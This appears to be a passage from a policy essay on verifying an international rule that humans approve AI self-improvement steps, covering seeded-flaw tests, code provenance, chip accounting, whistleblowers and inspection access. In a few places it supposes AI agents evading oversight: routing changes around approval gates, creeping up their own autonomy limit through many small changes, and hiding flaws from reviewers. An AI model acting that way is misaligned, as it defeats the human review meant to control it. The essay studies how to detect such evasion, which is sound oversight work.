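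Intent should affect the penalty but not the restrictions on risky changes, since a flaw does the same damage whether the approver was overworked or ordered to approve the change. If approvers at every developer miss most falsified experiments, it may be that nobody is to blame and people can't review these changes well enough. Suspending the changes everywhere would then make more sense than punishing whichever developer was tested first.

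### What the test never reaches

Seeded flaws test how well approvers review the changes submitted to them. A developer could have excellent approvers and still let most of its self-improvement steps proceed without their review.

Inspectors can look for these steps with *code provenance*, the record of where each piece of code and data came from and who approved it. They take a running training job, compute the digital fingerprints of its code and data, and compare them with the versions that approvers signed. Anything without a match skipped the gate or changed after approval. Inspectors should start from the job rather than the developer's list of changes, which may be incomplete. They could also ask twenty engineers how their last change got into training and check the answers against the log.

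A catch rate does not reveal a project that the developer never declared. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show inspectors what one team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. They suggest accounting for something finite, such as computing power, because the more of it inspectors can trace to declared work, the less remains for anything secret. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declare, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check. If chipmakers delivered 100,000 chips and declared projects account for 92,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 8,000.

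Chip accounting works well for large training runs, which need thousands of chips for months, but badly for improvements that need few chips, such as better tools for an existing model. Harack and colleagues consider a case where a perfect system covers 80% of another state's hardware and nothing covers the rest. They say that how worried a government should be depends on the political reasons for the agreement. Under a human-approval rule, the uncovered 20% would be a serious worry, at least once AI agents can make large gains with little computing power.

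People may reveal what chip records don't. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspections. When looking for secret sites, nuclear inspectors follow up tips from national intelligence agencies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control, to make it easier to report violations. Every visit would last the same time, so its length wouldn't show who had talked.

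Whistleblowing depends on many people knowing about the work. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 models and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but they warn that automation could reduce these numbers. Whistleblowers may therefore become scarcer as AI systems take over the work the human-approval rule is meant to control.

Harack and colleagues trust whistleblowing less. A state could hide a violation from everyone in the programme, employ only loyal people, or threaten employees' families. Their doubt seems right for a secret military project, but dozens of ordinary engineers may use a route around an approval gate every week without thinking of it as a secret.

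Small changes that are each harmless can also do harm together. In an invented example, a developer lets its AI agents work unsupervised for at most one hour. Over a year, agents propose 40 changes that each raise the limit by 5%, always with a sensible reason, and the limit ends at about seven hours. An approver could read every change closely and rightly find no defect in any.

Training runs raise a similar problem, because someone could split one large run into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues think checking a random sample of the jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt. Random checks would help less with the 40 changes, since an inspector who picked one would see only a 5% increase. It would be better for reviewers to compare the whole system every quarter with the last version that humans had examined in full. Inspectors could test this by seeding a series of changes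 that are dangerous only in combination. They should use a reference package, because one forgotten piece in a real system could be hard to find.

Combining several kinds of evidence makes cheating harder. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a violator has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1%. But if a developer's control team both inserts the seeded flaws and keeps the provenance records, one dishonest team could corrupt both kinds of evidence, and the chance could be as high as 5%. Different people should therefore be responsible for each.

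### A developer that catches 28 of 30

In a hypothetical case, a developer makes 900 changes in a year to how its models train. Its approvers catch 28 of 30 severe seeded flaws and pass every other part of the test. An embedded evaluator then compares the training jobs with the approval log and finds that 300 of the changes never went to the approvers.

At the gates, approvers caught 93% of the severe flaws. They catch none of the flaws in changes they never see, so their share of all serious flaws depends on where those flaws are:

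| Serious flaws in the changes that skipped the gates | Serious flaws that approvers catch overall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 33% | 62% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 90% | 9% |

If flaws are equally common in all 900 changes, approvers catch 62% of the flaws. A developer whose approvers saw every change would catch more, even if they caught only 70% of the flaws. If an AI agent were hiding something and could choose its route, it would avoid the approval gates, so the real catch rate might be much lower than 62%.

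The developer replies that the 300 changes were routine maintenance, which the agreement exempts. Inspectors can test this by examining 50 of them at random. If 16 or more of the 300 were self-improvement steps, the chance of finding none in the sample would be less than 5%. Finding none would be fairly good evidence for the developer's explanation, though an important self-improvement step might still be among the 250 changes not examined.

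Suppose instead that 20 of the 50 turn out to be self-improvement steps, which suggests about 120 among the 300. The inspectorate should then find both that review at the tested gates was adequate and that the developer broke the human-approval rule. The high catch rate doesn't excuse the breach, because no human made a decision on those steps. Whether the breach was deliberate is a separate question, since the changes may have gone through an emergency route that engineers built for urgent repairs and gradually came to prefer.

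The certificate could read: "Approvers at the six tested gates met the pass mark for seeded flaws from January to December. An estimated 120 self-improvement steps went ahead without passing through a gate. The inspectorate does not certify that the developer complied with the human-approval rule."

If all 900 changes had gone through the gates, the inspectorate could certify that review at the gates met the agreed standard and that inspectors found no change that had bypassed it. It still couldn't certify that the approved changes were free of flaws, that the resulting model was safe, that the developer had no secret project, or that the approvers were right to let the model become more capable.

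### A ladder of responses

States should decide before the first test what follows from each finding, because once a developer has failed, its government will have a reason to argue for something mild. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, similarly wants the parties to an AI agreement to settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. One possible ladder is:

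| Response | When to use it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | The first test was inconclusive | The inspectors have a usable result |
| Corrective plan | The approvers failed for a reason the developer can fix | They catch new flaws of the same class |
| Fewer approvals per reviewer | Heavy workload explains the misses | They pass at the lower workload |
| Suspension of a class of self-improvement steps | Approvers miss too many severe flaws of that class, or such steps keep skipping the gates | They pass a new test, and inspectors confirm that the steps go through the gates |
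| Referral to member states | The developer obstructs a test or ignores an earlier response | The member states decide |

The inspectorate shouldn't have to ask for a corrective plan before taking stronger action. If approvers catch 3 of 30 severe flaws, it would be reckless to let the same changes continue while the developer drafts one.

When the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors need to resolve the doubt before they choose a remedy. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors might escalate, from asking for clarification to investigating a particular team or site and then examining material that is normally off limits. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that computing clusters shut down during the investigation. For the 300 changes, inspectors might discover the emergency route within a day by asking one question.

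Reducing approvals from 40 a day to 15 would raise the average time available for each change from 12 minutes to 32. The developer might respond by merging three changes into one, so the limit should also cover the amount of code and data an approver reviews. More changes might also skip the gates, which is another reason to keep checking provenance.

Suspension would apply only to the affected kind of change. For example, a developer whose approvers keep missing leaked test questions might have to stop changing its training-data filters but could continue to work on chip-level code. The host state's law would need to make such an order binding. The suspension would also need to take effect quickly, because the next model might already be finished three months after a failed test. Daley makes a similar point about detection, writing that a system that detects a forbidden training run only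 after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending reciprocal market access as graduated consequences between states, and member states could use either after a referral. Baker and colleagues recommend partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that nobody can commit a serious violation through a series of unclear ones. The inspectorate could therefore treat a third inconclusive test in two years as a failure, unless the inspectorate itself was at fault.

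### Appeals and flaws written by rivals

A developer that fails should be able to appeal to a panel whose members had no part in the test. Since the adjudicators judge the fairness of each flaw before they see the results, the appeal should be about something else, such as a scoring error or an abnormal workload that week. Restrictions on severe classes should stay in force during the appeal, because a training run could finish before the panel decides. The panel should therefore have a short deadline, perhaps 30 days. The agreement should also specify who pays if the panel finds that the inspectors were wrong.

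Rival governments that doubt a pass should have the same right to a review, with limits on how often they can use it.

Rival states also have a reason to write harder flaws for each other. The temptation would be greatest if the rivals were the only inspectors, as the Americans and Soviets were under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, contrasts that model with the international civil servants of the OPCW and expects a future AI treaty to need a hybrid. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from the centre's research sprint, recommends starting with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. If states follow that order, the temptation to write harder flaws will be greatest at the start.

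Reference packages mostly avoid the problem because every developer gets the same flaws. An American author who writes flaws that are nearly impossible to catch will lower American developers' catch rates too. In-stream flaws lack this protection because each one has to fit a particular developer's systems.

For in-stream tests, the inspectorate could require a similar mix of difficulty for each side, as measured in pilot tests. Each set of 30 might include ten flaws that at least four of the five pilot engineers found, ten that two or three found, and ten that one or none found. A pilot engineer who wanted to help her country's developer could pretend to miss easy flaws so that they would count as hard. Inspectors could check for this by comparing her results with those on a reference package, where she gains nothing by pretending.

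Seeded flaws should be secret from the approvers, but people from more than one country must see each one before it counts. Otherwise, a state could fail any rival it liked with a flaw that nobody else had examined. Harack and colleagues want each major state to keep some tests for AI models that it never shows to anyone, so that developers can't train for them, but it would be a mistake to do the same with seeded flaws.

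### How much inspectors should see

The inspectorate needs far more access to check for bypassed gates or hidden projects than it does to run a seeded-flaw test. Published proposals disagree about how much access states should grant. None of their main methods involves planting flaws for human approvers to find, so the claims below about seeded tests are inferences.

*Whole-Lab Inspection*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes the most far-reaching inspections. Inspectors from the United States and China would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, question employees, and examine equipment, but they could not change anything. The article argues that this needs no new technology, since most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments.

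Such inspectors would probably find the 300 changes in the invented case, because they could compare the code in training with the approval log on any day they chose. They could also see how long approvers had for each change. But they would still need seeded flaws to find out how carefully approvers reviewed the changes. With read-only access, they would depend on the developer's control team to plant those flaws.

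The inspectors might need testing too. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use AI agents, including the company's own, to search the company's records for violations. A human inspector who follows up only what an AI agent reports has the same weakness as an approver who relies on her assistant. Someone could plant a record of a fictitious forbidden training run and see whether the inspectors notice it.

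The main objection to this level of access is espionage. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal AI companies' secrets through hacking and bribed employees, so inspection would change little. That seems to understate the risk. Even if secrets leak now, a government may not want to hand over all of them at once, and companies can improve their security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal that would also restrict AI development, acknowledges the risk more openly. It lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks and considers them worth accepting.

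Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour more access where technology isn't ready. They recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes partly because these can check loosely defined safety commitments, which technical methods often can't. "A human must approve" is such a commitment, and a seeded-flaw test would give inspectors a way to measure part of it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the methods they describe would withstand superintelligent AI. The same doubt applies to seeded flaws, since an AI system far more capable than the people who write the flaws could probably recognise them and hide flaws of its own.

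Baker and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality. Their checks would focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, and inspectors would see sensitive material only if less intrusive checks left a doubt. This limited access suits a seeded-flaw test well, because the inspectorate needs only counts and signed statements until something looks wrong. But the focus on large projects would leave many small changes outside the checks, so the approval gates would matter more.

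Harack and colleagues prefer to verify hardware because checks on people don't scale as well and may give much less certainty. They think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years with a serious effort. Hardware checks could establish which code ran, and seeded flaws could then show how well people had reviewed it.

NIPP (2026), a think tank on American defence policy, rejects counting and capping AI as if it were a weapon. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and the rivalry as a competition over chips, factories, talent and energy. That is a fair objection to treaties that limit each country's total AI capacity. The objection is weaker against a human-approval rule, which sets no cap, though it still applies to the chip accounting that would support the rule.

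Daley's warning is about politics. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed the inspections most.

Daley expects AI verification to run into a loop. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. A pass mark could feed this loop. A government that didn't want an agreement could insist on a 99% catch rate, knowing the test would need hundreds of flaws, and present the demand as ordinary caution. Panda also warns against designing verification around the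 worst case.

Daley proposes *filterability* to slow the loop, meaning that inspectors can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what the inspectors kept. The count from a seeded-flaw test nearly meets this standard, but writing the flaws does not, because somebody has to study the developer's systems first.

Daley also wants experts from rival states to test verification methods together before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. American and Chinese engineers could start with one reference package and compare which flaws they missed.
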